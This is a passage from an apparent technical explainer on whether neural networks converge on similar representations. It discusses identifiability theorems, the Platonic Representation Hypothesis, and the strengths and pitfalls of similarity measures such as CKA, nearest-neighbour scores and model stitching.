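Roeder and colleagues tested the idea on four sizes of GPT-2, which break both of these last conditions. They ran about 2,000 sentences through the models and measured how strongly the representations correlated after the best linear matching. The last layers matched much better than three earlier ones. This is encouraging because the theorem doesn't strictly apply to these models, but one would also expect models that predict the same tokens to be most alike right next to the output. The earlier layers have no corresponding theorem.

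### Models that almost agree

The proof relies on the ratio between the probabilities of any two outputs, even when both are very unlikely. Training barely constrains the ratios between unlikely outputs. Suppose two networks both give *dog* a probability of 99.99% for a photograph of a dog. The first gives *truck* ten times the probability of *ship*, and the second gives it a tenth. Their losses are almost the same, but the equations that determine the last layer are quite different.

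*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that two models can make nearly identical predictions and still have very different representations. It measures the disagreement between their predictions by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average extra loss from using one model's probabilities when the other's are correct. In the paper's construction, the inputs in each category form a cluster near that category's g vector. A second model has the same clusters, but with the categories shuffled among them. Lengthening all the g vectors makes both models more confident in the same answers, so their predictions converge, but the f vectors don't change. In a simulation, increasing the length from 3 to 18 cut the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The average correlation between the two representations, after the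 best linear matching, never exceeded 0.001.

Something like this shuffling also occurs in training. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with only two units in the last hidden layer on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Two runs had nearly the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but arranged the categories differently. In one, the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in the other they lay between the cars and the horses. The average correlation after linear matching was 0.55.

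That experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. The two networks were equally good, but the KL divergence between the runs was about 1.1, so their outputs were far from matching. A two-dimensional layer also tends to force the ten clusters into a ring, where each has room for only two neighbours. With hundreds of dimensions, the truck cluster could be near the clusters for cars, ships and horses at once.

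Nielsen's group also found a measure of disagreement between models that, when small enough, guarantees similar representations. It compares log probabilities across the outputs without discounting unlikely ones. If two models differ by at most ε on this measure, their last layers differ by at most 2Mε on a scale from 0 to 1, where M is the number of values in the layer. For a layer of 768 values, this bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.00065, and even the two-dimensional CIFAR-10 models weren't close enough for it to apply. So there is currently no guarantee for practical networks. Natural latents have the same weakness, as the example of the two computer files showed.

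### One function, many insides

Earlier layers have more freedom because later layers can compensate for changes in them. The simplest example is a network with two weight matrices and nothing nonlinear between them. It turns an input x into a hidden representation h = W₁x and then into an output W₂h. For any invertible matrix A,

W₂W₁ = (W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁)

so the hidden representation can change from h to Ah without any change in what the network computes.

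Suppose a network receives two numbers, how furry something is and how big it is, and has to output the same two numbers. A mouse is (1, 0), a horse is (1, 1) and a car is (0, 1). If the hidden layer copies the input, the dot product of horse and mouse is 1, and so is that of horse and car. If the hidden layer instead multiplies furriness by 10 and the output weights divide it by 10, the dot product of horse and mouse is 100, while that of horse and car is still 1. Multiplying size instead would make the horse more similar to the car. All these networks give the same output for every input, but someone who looked only at their hidden layers would draw different conclusions about whether a horse is more like a mouse or a car.

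Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out the complete set of solutions for such networks and looked for a reason to prefer some of them. Good performance on new data is no reason, since it depends only on the product W₂W₁. Robustness to noise in the inputs depends only on the product too. Noise in the weights is different. Errors in W₂ do more damage when the hidden activations are large, and errors in W₁ do more damage when W₂ is large. With suitably scaled noise, the expected extra loss grows with

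‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

where X contains all the training inputs and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Shrinking the activations means enlarging W₂, so there is a best compromise, and it fixes the hidden representation up to a rotation or reflection. All the similarities between inputs are then the same in every such network.

Weight decay, a more familiar preference, has a similar effect. It is a common addition to training that pushes down the sum of all squared weights. That sum is 4 for the network that copies its input, which is the lowest possible, and about 102 for the one that multiplies furriness by 10. But "the simplest solution" is ambiguous even in a network this small, because the two preferences don't generally select the same similarities. The dot product of mouse and car is 0 under weight decay and about −0.21 in the most noise-resistant network trained on just these three inputs.

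In a ReLU network, each neuron outputs zero whenever its input is negative, so an arbitrary rotation of the neurons would change the function, unlike in a linear network. One can still reorder, rescale or duplicate neurons, or add new ones that don't affect the output. The limit on rotation makes individual neurons somewhat more meaningful than they are in a linear network, but very strange solutions are still possible if only the final answer matters. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network on handwritten digits, then altered its hidden activations for 1,024 of the digits so that a plot of them formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted labels stayed the same across the whole training set.

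Something in ordinary training narrows the range of representations a network learns. The hidden layer of the original network in Braun's study had a structure that reflected the digit classes. When Braun's group added noise to the weights, rescaled networks and those with extra neurons lost accuracy faster than the originals.

### What could select one solution

The randomness of training may help determine which solution a network reaches. After each small batch of examples, stochastic gradient descent moves the weights a short way against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Because the steps have a finite size and the batches differ, training approximately minimises the loss plus a small penalty on the squared gradients of individual examples. Networks with the same loss can have different penalties, so training can favour those with smaller ones.

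*Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) proves that in one model this penalty leads all networks to the same representation. Each network is a stack of trainable linear layers between two fixed invertible matrices, which stand in for the rest of the architecture. Two networks may differ in depth, width and fixed matrices. They may also receive the inputs in different forms, as long as an invertible matrix converts one form into the other. At the minimum of the penalised loss, the similarities between inputs are the same in every layer of both networks, up to a constant factor.

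A two-layer network shows why. The gradient for W₂ is large when the hidden activations h are large, and the gradient for W₁ is large when W₂ is large. If the label noise is equally strong in every direction, the penalty is a weighted sum of ‖W₂‖² and the average of ‖h‖². The same two terms appeared for noisy weights, and the weighting changes only the overall scale of h, so noisy labels and noisy weights lead to the same similarities.

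The form of the inputs makes no difference because the penalty involves h, not W₁ alone. If someone records size in millimetres instead of metres, W₁ can shrink to compensate and leave h unchanged. With weight decay, the form of the inputs does matter, because weight decay penalises W₁ directly. *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025), which contains the original theorem, likewise distinguishes balanced gradients, which lead to universal representations, from balanced weights, which don't. Many real networks train with both gradient noise and weight decay, and their effects can conflict.

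The theorem also requires the errors that remain after training to be independent of the input, and Ziyin and Chuang note that the alignment breaks down otherwise. This assumption fails for practically every classifier and language model. For example, a classifier has almost no error on a sharp photograph of a dog but a large error on a blurred one. The theorem's conclusion is also too strong for real networks. It implies that all layers of a network have the same similarities between inputs, but pictures of two spaniels typically become close only in later layers. Ziyin and Chuang describe the alignment between existing models as rather weak. They have found a mechanism that favours alignment, but nobody yet knows how much it contributes in practice.

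Another candidate is a preference for small world models. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) represents a world model as a transducer, a machine with hidden states that receives an action at each step, emits an observation and moves to a new state. For example, a two-state machine can alternate between printing 0 and 1 while someone presses "continue", and keep its current state when they press "stay". A four-state machine can behave identically, and merging its states in pairs gives the two-state machine. If all machines with the same behaviour could be reduced to one smallest machine, learners with a bias towards simplicity would favour the same one.

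Without further restrictions, machines that behave similarly may not all reduce to a common machine. Cifuentes describes a simple behaviour for which no such common machine exists, even if the reduction is allowed to be quite inaccurate. But a common machine does exist for a large class of behaviours of linear transducers, whose states are vectors and whose steps are linear maps. The smallest linear transducers for all sufficiently similar behaviours map onto it, with an error proportional to the difference in behaviour.

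Predictive transducers, whose states contain nothing about the future beyond what past actions and observations reveal, also have a unique smallest form for each behaviour. But a tiny change in behaviour can alter that form drastically, because two machines may behave very differently after a history that almost never occurs. The form is stable if behaviours are compared with full weight on every possible history, however unlikely. Nielsen's group found essentially the same remedy for unlikely outputs, and it has the same drawback, since ordinary training doesn't reward agreement on rare cases.

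Applying this to neural networks requires assuming that they contain such machines and that training finds the smallest ones. Cifuentes cites experiments that found predictive structure of this kind in transformers, but none that found linear transducers.

### The case for a Platonic representation

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh et al., 2024) gives three reasons to expect networks' representations to converge: training on many tasks, greater model capacity and a bias toward simple solutions.

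The argument from tasks is that fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, so broader training leaves less choice. This is convincing about which information a layer contains. A layer that supports both a dog detector and a brightness meter must carry information about both dogs and brightness. But each task can have its own output weights, which can include A⁻¹ just as W₂ did, so if a hidden layer h supports a thousand tasks, Ah does too. More tasks can help meet the diversity condition, since each extra output may add an equation, but beyond that they don't determine which inputs lie close together.

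The argument from capacity is that larger networks can represent more functions, so two architectures are more likely to have a good solution in common. This assumes that training will find the common solution. Larger networks also have more ways to compute any given function, so greater size could instead make networks less similar. Small experiments have found the increase in similarity that Huh and colleagues expected. Roeder and colleagues varied the number of hidden units in an image model from 64 to 8,192 and found that wider networks were more similar after linear matching. Nielsen and colleagues saw the same trend between widths of 16 and 256 on an artificial task. Neither study compared different architectures, though.

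Of the three, only simplicity can favor one network over another when both compute the same function. Deep networks tend to find simple fits to their data, and Huh and colleagues argued that this tendency grows with size. It can make two networks converge only if the same solutions are simple for both. The mouse and the car show that two reasonable measures of simplicity can conflict even within one architecture. A convolutional network and a transformer don't have corresponding weights, so keeping weights small may not favor the same solutions in both.

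Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, found that language models' representations were more alike on problems that few models solved than on problems that most solved. One might expect the reverse if convergence comes from representing the world correctly. They compared models on 800 reasoning problems using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how far two representations agree on the similarities among all inputs. Among 14 models, the average score was 0.897 on problems that at most four models solved and 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved. Mathematics was an exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones.

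This does little to weaken Huh's argument, which is about models becoming more capable, not about which problems are easy for them. In a control, networks with random weights also scored higher than trained ones (0.864 against 0.612), so raw CKA scores are a poor guide to what networks have learned. Usama and Chang report that scores fell from 0.875 to 0.274 after the layer where a probe could first predict whether the model would answer correctly. This drop can still be consistent with the good match between the last layers of GPT-2 models, because CKA is sensitive to stretching, which the linear matching on GPT-2 ignored.

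Huh and colleagues also derived what networks might converge on. They imagined a world that consists of a sequence of discrete events, and a contrastive learner, which trains by telling real pairs from random ones. Half the time it sees two events that occurred close together, and half the time two events drawn independently. A real pair (a, b) turns up with probability P(a, b), and a random one with probability P(a)P(b). The odds that a given pair is real are therefore P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b)). If the learner uses f(a)·f(b) as its estimate of the log odds, then at the optimum

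f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))]

The right-hand side is the pointwise mutual information of a and b, which measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. Suppose barks and jingling leads each make up 1% of events, and a bark with a jingling lead makes up 0.5% of neighbouring pairs. The value is then log 50, or about 3.9. If a camera and a microphone each record every event using its own code, with exactly one symbol per event, these probabilities are the same for both, so a learner trained on either recording would arrive at 3.9.

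This conclusion is stronger than Roeder's because the dot products between all the vectors determine those vectors up to a rotation or reflection. In Roeder's theorem, f can change by any invertible matrix A as long as g changes by the inverse of A's transpose. Here f and g are the same function, so A must equal the inverse of its own transpose, which is true only of rotations and reflections.

The derivation requires both learners to reach the optimum, which is hard for rare events because a pair that almost never occurs has little effect on the loss but can have a very large negative pointwise mutual information. It also requires that suitable vectors exist. The dot product of a vector with itself can't be negative, so no vector can represent an event that follows itself less often than chance would predict. Huh and colleagues gave conditions on the world under which this problem doesn't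 arise. Finally, both learners need data with the same statistics, but a collection of photographs and a collection of web pages may differ greatly in what appears alongside dogs.

The assumption that each recording has exactly one symbol per event is the least realistic, as Huh and colleagues acknowledged. Photographs leave out smells and sounds, and captions leave out much more. "A dog on a lead" fits many photographs that differ in breed, pose and background, so a learner trained on captions can't recover those differences. The argument could still apply to the information that photographs and captions share, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

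## How is the likeness of two networks measured?

Suppose the two laboratories show the same 1,000 photographs to both networks and record the activations of one layer in each. Each laboratory then has a table with a row for every photograph and a column for every neuron. The obvious way to compare the tables is column by column, checking whether neuron 1 in one network responds to the same photographs as neuron 1 in the other.

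Matching neurons by number doesn't work, because their order is arbitrary. The neuron that responds to dogs could be number 1 in one network and number 412 in the other. Searching for each neuron's best partner can also fail, because networks can mix features. Suppose one network has a neuron for furriness and a neuron for size, while the other has neurons for their sum and their difference. The second layer is a rotated version of the first (apart from scale), but if furriness and size are unrelated and vary equally, no neuron correlates with any neuron in the other network at more than about 0.71. And if one layer has 768 neurons and the other has 2,048, most of the neurons in the wider layer can't have a partner of their own.

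Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, avoided the problem by comparing photographs instead of neurons. For each network, they measured how similar its responses were to every pair of 1,000 photographs. This gives a 1,000 × 1,000 table however many neurons the network has, so two networks' tables can be compared entry by entry.

Kornblith and colleagues also had to choose which differences to ignore. They chose a measure that ignores rotations, reflections and overall scale, but not stretching in some directions more than others. A broader measure would ignore any difference that an invertible matrix could produce, since Roeder's theorem relates the last layers of two matching models by such a matrix. But Kornblith's group proved that this kind of measure gives every pair of networks the same score when a layer has at least as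 many neurons as there are inputs. With 1,000 photographs and 2,048 neurons, for example, a linear map can turn practically any set of activations into any other. Stretching also matters to training, which proceeds fastest along the directions in which the data vary most.

### Linear CKA

Let X be the table of activations for one network, with n inputs and d₁ neurons, and let Y be the table for the other, with the same inputs and d₂ neurons. First subtract each column's average. Then K = XXᵀ contains the dot product of every pair of inputs in the first network, and L = YYᵀ does the same for the second. Linear CKA is

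CKA(X, Y) = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

*Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains that this number is the cosine of the angle between the two tables when each is written out as one long vector. We can also calculate it from the neurons as ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖), where ‖·‖² is again the sum of the squared entries.

CKA counts stretching as a difference, as the example of the mouse, the horse and the car from the previous section shows. The network that copies its input and the one that multiplies furriness by 10 give identical outputs, but the CKA between their hidden layers is 0.80. Between the network that multiplies furriness and the one that multiplies size, it is 0.27. So a low CKA doesn't show that two networks compute different things.

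A high CKA can also mislead, because the largest dot products contribute most to the score. Two networks that both place animals far from vehicles can score close to 1 even if they arrange dog breeds in completely different ways. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) cites earlier work in which researchers raised or lowered CKA by shifting a subset of the inputs, without changing what the network did.

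### The mutual nearest-neighbour score

Huh and colleagues used a different score for most of their evidence on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. For each input i, find its k nearest neighbours in the first network, N_X(i), and in the second, N_Y(i). The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

score = (1/n) Σ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

For example, suppose two networks each place five photographs along a line, and let k = 2.

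| Photograph | Position in A | Position in B | Nearest two in A | Nearest two in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaniel | 0 | 10 | poodle, wolf | poodle, wolf | 2 |
| Poodle | 1 | 15 | spaniel, wolf | spaniel, wolf | 2 |
| Wolf | 3 | 0 | poodle, spaniel | spaniel, poodle | 2 |
| Car | 7 | 60 | truck, wolf | truck, poodle | 1 |
| Truck | 8 | 50 | car, wolf | car, poodle | 1 |

The networks share 8 of the 10 neighbours, so the score is 0.8. Their CKA is 0.73. If both vehicles were another 1,000 units away in network B, every photograph would keep the same neighbours, so the score would still be 0.8. But CKA would rise to 0.89, because the gap between animals and vehicles would outweigh all the other differences between photographs.

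The two measures therefore differ in two ways. The nearest-neighbour score is local, while CKA is global. The nearest-neighbour score also ignores distances once the neighbours are listed, whereas CKA uses the size of every dot product. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that when two networks agree on one measure but not the other, either difference could be the reason.

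The nearest-neighbour score becomes more local as the set of inputs grows. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a car and its caption. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour may be the only other car for both an image network and a language model, because nothing closer is available. In a large collection, the image network's nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car. The paper reports that, for the image network DINOv2, the average cosine similarity between a photograph and its nearest neighbour was 0.80 in a collection of 1,024 and 0.91 in a collection of a million. A score from 1,024 inputs therefore mostly reflects broad categories, even with k = 10.

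### Scores that arise by chance

A similarity score means little unless we know what unrelated networks would get. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) find that greater network width and depth both raise this chance level.

To see the effect of width, suppose X and Y contain only independent random numbers from a standard Gaussian, with n inputs and d neurons in each. The two representations are unrelated, so we'd want a CKA near zero.

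The numerator of the second CKA formula is ‖XᵀY‖². XᵀY has d² entries, each a sum of n products of independent numbers. These sums average zero, but their squares average n, so ‖XᵀY‖² is about d²n.

The bottom is larger. XᵀX has d entries on its diagonal, each a sum of n squares, so each is about n and its square is about n². The remaining d(d − 1) entries behave like those of XᵀY, with squares that average n. So ‖XᵀX‖² is about dn² + d²n, or dn(n + d), and the same goes for ‖YᵀY‖². This gives

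CKA ≈ d²n / [dn(n + d)] = d / (n + d)

With 1,024 inputs and 1,024 neurons, two sets of pure noise score about 0.5. With 4,096 neurons, they score about 0.8. If the two networks have different widths, the chance score is the geometric mean of the scores for each width. The usual comparison of vision and language models uses 1,024 inputs, and the ratio of neurons to inputs ranges from 0.19 to 8.

This happens because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. In both tables, the dot products between different inputs are small compared with the diagonal entries, which are the dot products of each input with itself. The diagonals match, and as d grows they dominate the score, although they contain no information about which inputs are alike. Extra width also inflates the score when two representations do share something. Gröger and colleagues construct a case in which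 the true CKA could be 0.25, for example, but the measured value approaches 1 as the layers get wider and the number of inputs stays the same.

A debiased version of CKA removes the contribution of the diagonal. Murphy's group used both versions to compare two convolutional networks with brain recordings of people looking at the same photographs. When they shuffled the recordings so that each was paired with the wrong photograph, ordinary CKA fell slightly for fMRI recordings and not at all for MEG recordings. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled recordings. With the correct pairing, it was slightly positive for fMRI but still zero for MEG.

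The nearest-neighbour score has a much lower chance level. If the two lists of neighbours are unrelated, each neighbour on one list has a k/(n − 1) chance of being on the other, so the expected score is k/(n − 1). For k = 10 and n = 1,024 that is about 0.01, whatever the width of the layers. (For the five photographs it is 0.5, which makes 0.8 less impressive.)

Deeper networks can look more alike by chance because they have more layers to compare. Researchers seldom know which layers of two networks correspond, so they usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two 24-layer networks have 576 pairs of layers. If each pair had an independent 1% chance of passing some threshold by luck, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.99⁵⁷⁶, or 99.7%. For two 2-layer networks, it is about 4%. Real layers aren't independent, since neighbouring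 layers are similar, but Gröger's group shows that the best chance score can exceed the average by an amount that grows with √log M, where M is the number of pairs.

This applies to the nearest-neighbour score too, but the search adds more when the chance scores vary more. For Gaussian noise with 1,024 inputs and neurons, CKA varies by less than 0.001, so the best of 576 independent scores would be only about 0.002 above the average. Width is a far bigger problem in this case. Layers in a real network can also have different chance levels, and a search for the best pair will favour those with the highest.

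### Correcting a score by shuffling

The formula for Gaussian noise can't simply be subtracted from a real score, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which lowers the chance level. Gröger and colleagues estimate it from the activations themselves:

1. Compute the score in the usual way, including any search for the best pair of layers.
2. Shuffle the order of the inputs in one network, using the same shuffle for all its layers. The activations are unchanged, but the photograph of a spaniel in one network may now be paired with a truck in the other.
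3. Repeat the whole calculation, including the search, and record the result.
4. Do this at least 200 times with different shuffles.
5. Sort the shuffled scores together with the real one, and find the threshold τ that marks off the top 5%. With 200 shuffles, it is the 191st of the 201 values, counting up from the lowest.
6. If the real score s is above τ, the calibrated score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ). Otherwise it is zero.

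For example, a raw CKA of 0.85 becomes 0.70 if τ is 0.5, but only 0.25 if τ is 0.8. A raw CKA of 1 stays at 1 in both cases.

Step 3 is easy to get wrong. If we calibrate each pair of layers separately and then choose the best pair, we inflate the result again.

Gröger's group tested the method on artificial data with 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 dimensions. When the two representations were independent, raw scores rose with the number of dimensions, but calibrated scores stayed at zero and false alarms occurred no more than 5% of the time. This also held for noise with more extreme values than a Gaussian. When the researchers added a shared signal, the method detected it more reliably as the signal grew stronger. For CKA, its results closely matched those of the debiased version, but shuffling also works for measures that nobody has derived a correction for. In real networks, the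 method removes much of the apparent convergence on CKA and leaves the nearest-neighbour results largely intact.

The false-alarm guarantee holds only if the inputs are interchangeable when the networks are unrelated. If the collection contains ten photographs of each dog, shuffling freely breaks up groups that would stay together by chance, so the researcher has to keep each dog's photographs together when shuffling. Similarity also has no natural scale. A calibrated score of 0.25 is evidence of more agreement than chance would produce, but it doesn't mean that the networks share a quarter of their concepts.

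### Untrained networks as a second baseline

Even a calibrated score can be high for networks that have learned nothing. Two photographs with nearly the same pixels will usually produce similar activations in a network with random weights, because a small change in the input makes only a small change in the output. The same pairs of photographs can therefore produce similar activations in two untrained networks. Shuffling can't correct for this, because it removes the similarity that comes from the pixels as well as any that comes from training.

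Gröger and colleagues fed the same inputs to unrelated random networks, and calibrated CKA stayed at zero. But those inputs were Gaussian noise, which doesn't form groups of similar items as photographs do. Usama and Chang gave real text to their random networks, which outscored trained ones on raw CKA.

A claim that training makes two networks alike needs a comparison with untrained copies of both, run on the same inputs. This matters especially when comparing architectures. Two convolutional networks process nearby pixels together even before training, so some of their similarity may come from their architecture. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) uses regression to remove the effect of similarities among the inputs. This corrects for the inputs, but a comparison with untrained networks also shows what the architecture contributes.

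### Stitching

Stitching tests directly whether one network can use another's activations, whereas CKA and the nearest-neighbour score only compare them. A small map connects the early layers of network A to the late layers of network B. Researchers freeze both sets of layers and train only the map, usually to make the hybrid give the correct labels, then test the hybrid on new inputs. If it does about as well as B alone, they usually conclude that A's activations where the map attaches contain the information B's later layers need.

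The map must be flexible enough to translate between the two layers. But *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) notes that it mustn't give the hybrid more capacity than the two halves had. Otherwise the map could solve the task itself. A common choice for convolutional networks is a linear map that mixes the channels in the same way at every position in the image.

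*Model Stitching* (2023) reports successfully stitching late layers of one network into much earlier layers of another. Its authors had expected each layer to match at most one or two nearby layers, because networks are usually thought to discard detail from layer to layer. Either the late layers had kept the detail, or stitching can succeed between layers that represent different things.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, make a strong case for the second explanation. They used images of handwritten digits in which each digit had its own background colour, such as red for 0 and green for 1. They trained one network to classify by colour and another by shape. When they stitched the early layers of the colour network to the late layers of the shape network, the hybrid did better than the shape network alone, wherever they joined the two.

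The colour network might still have passed on some information about shape, so they removed the digits. They trained a network on plain patches of colour and stitched it into one trained on grey digits, again training the map on plain colours. The digit network had an accuracy of 99.0% on its own task, and the hybrid reached 100% on the colours. The map had learned to send red to activations that the later layers classified as a 0.

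Smith and colleagues then replaced the first network's activations with clusters of random vectors, one cluster per category, and stitched these into a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Accuracy was below 5% when they stitched at either of the first two blocks, but it reached 97% at the third and 100% at later ones. The ResNet's own accuracy on photographs was 76%. They also stitched a network that classifies digits to itself with the labels moved up by one, so that a 7 counted as an 8. This worked too, especially in the later layers, even though a network that distinguishes 7s from 8s must represent them differently.

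Their explanation is that the map only needs to pair up clusters. If A's layer sorts the inputs into well-separated groups, a simple map can send each group to a region that B's later layers already assign to the right label, whatever A used to sort them. When they spread out the random clusters enough to make the clusters overlap, accuracy fell.

The experiments with plain colours, random clusters and shifted labels all trained the map on a task that B had never learned, which isn't how researchers normally use stitching. But the first experiment with coloured digits followed the normal procedure and still couldn't separate colour from shape.

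Failed stitches are also hard to interpret. Smith's group could stitch a standard ImageNet network into one trained on images with altered textures, but not the other way round. The failure may have occurred because the representations were incompatible, the second network was too weak, or training missed a map that would have worked.

One remedy is to change how the map is trained. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) contrasts training on the task with direct matching, in which the map is trained to turn A's activations for each input into B's activations for the same input. A map trained this way couldn't turn A's activations for a 7 into B's activations for an 8, but if every 0 in the collection were red, it could still turn A's representation of red into B's representation of a 0. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* attributes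 the failure that Smith and colleagues found to this kind of confusion, because ordinary stitching doesn't account for which changes to the input each network ignores. The colour network ignores a change of digit and the shape network ignores a change of background, so testing them on a 7 with a red background should distinguish them.

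## Do networks represent the world more alike as they become more capable?

If there are good ways to summarize the world, networks that model it more accurately might be more alike, because they have had more chance to find them. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reported this pattern, even between networks trained only on photographs and networks trained only on text. Later work supports part of this claim. More capable language models do group things more like image networks do, at least up to a point, when the groups are broad. There is much less evidence that the two kinds of network match in fine detail or in the distances they represent between things.

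### The 2024 experiments

Huh and colleagues first tested 78 image networks on 19 classification tasks. They grouped the networks by how many tasks they solved and measured the mutual nearest-neighbour score within each group, using 1,000 photographs of places and k = 10. The groups that solved more tasks had higher scores, meaning that their networks represented the photographs more alike.

The 78 networks differed in more than strength, though. Sixty-one were convolutional, and 49 of those were small networks, each trained on a different set of images, many of them synthetic. The other 17 of the 78 were vision transformers, including all the largest networks. So the strong networks may have been alike partly because they shared an architecture and had trained on natural photographs.

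The better-known experiment compared image networks with language models. Huh's group took 1,024 photographs from Wikipedia, gave the photographs to the image network, and gave their captions to the language model. They then scored how well the two networks' nearest neighbours matched. For a photograph of a spaniel, for example, they took the ten nearest photographs and counted how many of their captions were also among the nearest neighbours of the spaniel's caption. They reported the best score from any pair of layers.

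The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, and the image networks were vision transformers with various training objectives. The better a language model predicted text from the web, the more similar its representations were to those of the image networks, and the relationship was nearly linear. Larger image networks also tended to have representations more like those of the language models. CLIP, an image network trained to match photographs with captions, had the most similar representations, which is unsurprising because it had also learned from text.

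The trend in scores reached only 0.16, so on average fewer than two of the ten neighbours matched. Chance would give about 0.01, so the agreement is real, but Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap to a perfect score of 1 was noise or a major difference between the networks.

They had first tried CKA, which showed only a very weak trend, even between networks of the same kind. When they varied the number of neighbours, k, the trend became clearer as k got smaller. They argued that CKA is too strict, because it probably doesn't matter exactly how similar an orange and Bill Gates are in a network's representation. That's a reasonable argument, but switching measures after a weak result makes the stronger result less convincing until someone explains why the two results differ.

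### Correcting for width and depth

Gröger and colleagues repeated the experiment with 12 language models and 17 image networks (204 pairs) and used shuffling to calibrate the scores. They then measured how closely each score followed the language models' ranking by capability. After calibration, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, which measures how far apart two sets of points remain after rotating one to fit the other as closely as possible. The correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed at about 0.85.

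Most of the raw CKA trend therefore came from the greater width and depth of the larger models. It's hard to say whether any real trend remains, because a correlation of 0.45 could easily arise by chance among 12 language models from three families. The correlation of 0.86 is compatible with Huh's description of the CKA trend as very weak, because a correlation measures how closely the points follow a line, not how steep the line is.

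Gröger's group also tried a form of CKA that counts only nearby inputs but still uses their distances. After calibration, it showed no alignment. They concluded that networks increasingly place the same inputs near each other, but not at the same distances. They named this weaker version of Huh's claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

Gröger and colleagues also compared the same language models with four sizes of a video network called VideoMAE. The nearest-neighbour trend appeared with the two larger sizes, but better language models didn't match the two smaller ones much more closely.

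### From a thousand photographs to 15 million

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1% of the collection. Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 photographs and captions as starting points, but searched for neighbours in collections of up to 15 million pairs so that closer neighbours were available. For the image network DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA-3B, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 at k = 10 and from 0.058 to 0.001 at k = 1. The score remained stable when k was always 1% of the collection.

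A calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose two networks sort photographs into the same 100 equal categories but arrange the photographs within each category at random. In a collection of 1,024, each category has about ten members, so a photograph's ten nearest neighbours are almost the whole category and the score is close to 1. In a collection of 15 million, each category has 150,000 members. Each network's ten neighbours are then a random draw from the same 150,000, and the score is about 0.00007. If k is 1% of the collection, the neighbours are always the whole category and the score stays near 1.

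Real networks agree less than this about categories and perhaps more about the items within each category. A score of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times what chance would give with 15 million pairs. Koepke's group had already argued that this ratio isn't the relevant measure, since identical representations would have the same neighbours in a collection of any size. They also found that most of the matches that remained in the large collections were near-duplicates their filter had missed, such as a photograph and a copy cropped a few pixels to one side.

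When Koepke and colleagues compared two language models, or two image networks, in the same large collections, the scores stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 instead of collapsing. This is good evidence that networks with the same kind of input share fine structure. It's less conclusive about the gap between photographs and text, because two language models receive the same caption and both lack whatever it leaves out. An image network's photograph can show a dog's pose when the caption gives only its breed.

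If missing information is the problem, longer captions should help. Huh and colleagues had already found that agreement rose with caption length. Koepke's group tested captions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet. They measured agreement with representational similarity analysis (RSA), which ranks all pairs of inputs by distance in each network and correlates the two rankings. Agreement between DINOv2 and 12 language models improved up to about 100–250 words, then levelled off at 51–58% of the agreement between two image networks. So a lack of detail in the captions explains some of the gap but probably not all of it, although even 500 words can't specify everything in a photograph.

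On CKA, the same comparison reached 83–92% of the level for two image networks. Koepke and colleagues attribute the difference to CKA's emphasis on the broadest distinctions. When they kept only the three strongest directions of variation in each network, the RSA score was 0.75, and adding the remaining directions lowered it to 0.55. Another of their results fits this account less well. When they ranked pairs of photographs only within a category, the language models reached 77–85% of the image networks' level, a higher percentage than for the whole collection. The disagreement therefore can't lie only in how the networks arrange photographs within a category.

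The nearest-neighbour score itself also has a problem when photographs and captions don't correspond one to one. Koepke's group tested this with a dataset that has 12 generated images for each text prompt and 11 generated captions for each photograph. Adding images per prompt or captions per photograph lowered the score, even when the group counted any image or caption from the right source as a match. An image's nearest neighbour was often another image of the same prompt, while the prompt's nearest neighbour had to be a different prompt. Some of the drop in the collection of 15 million may have the same cause.

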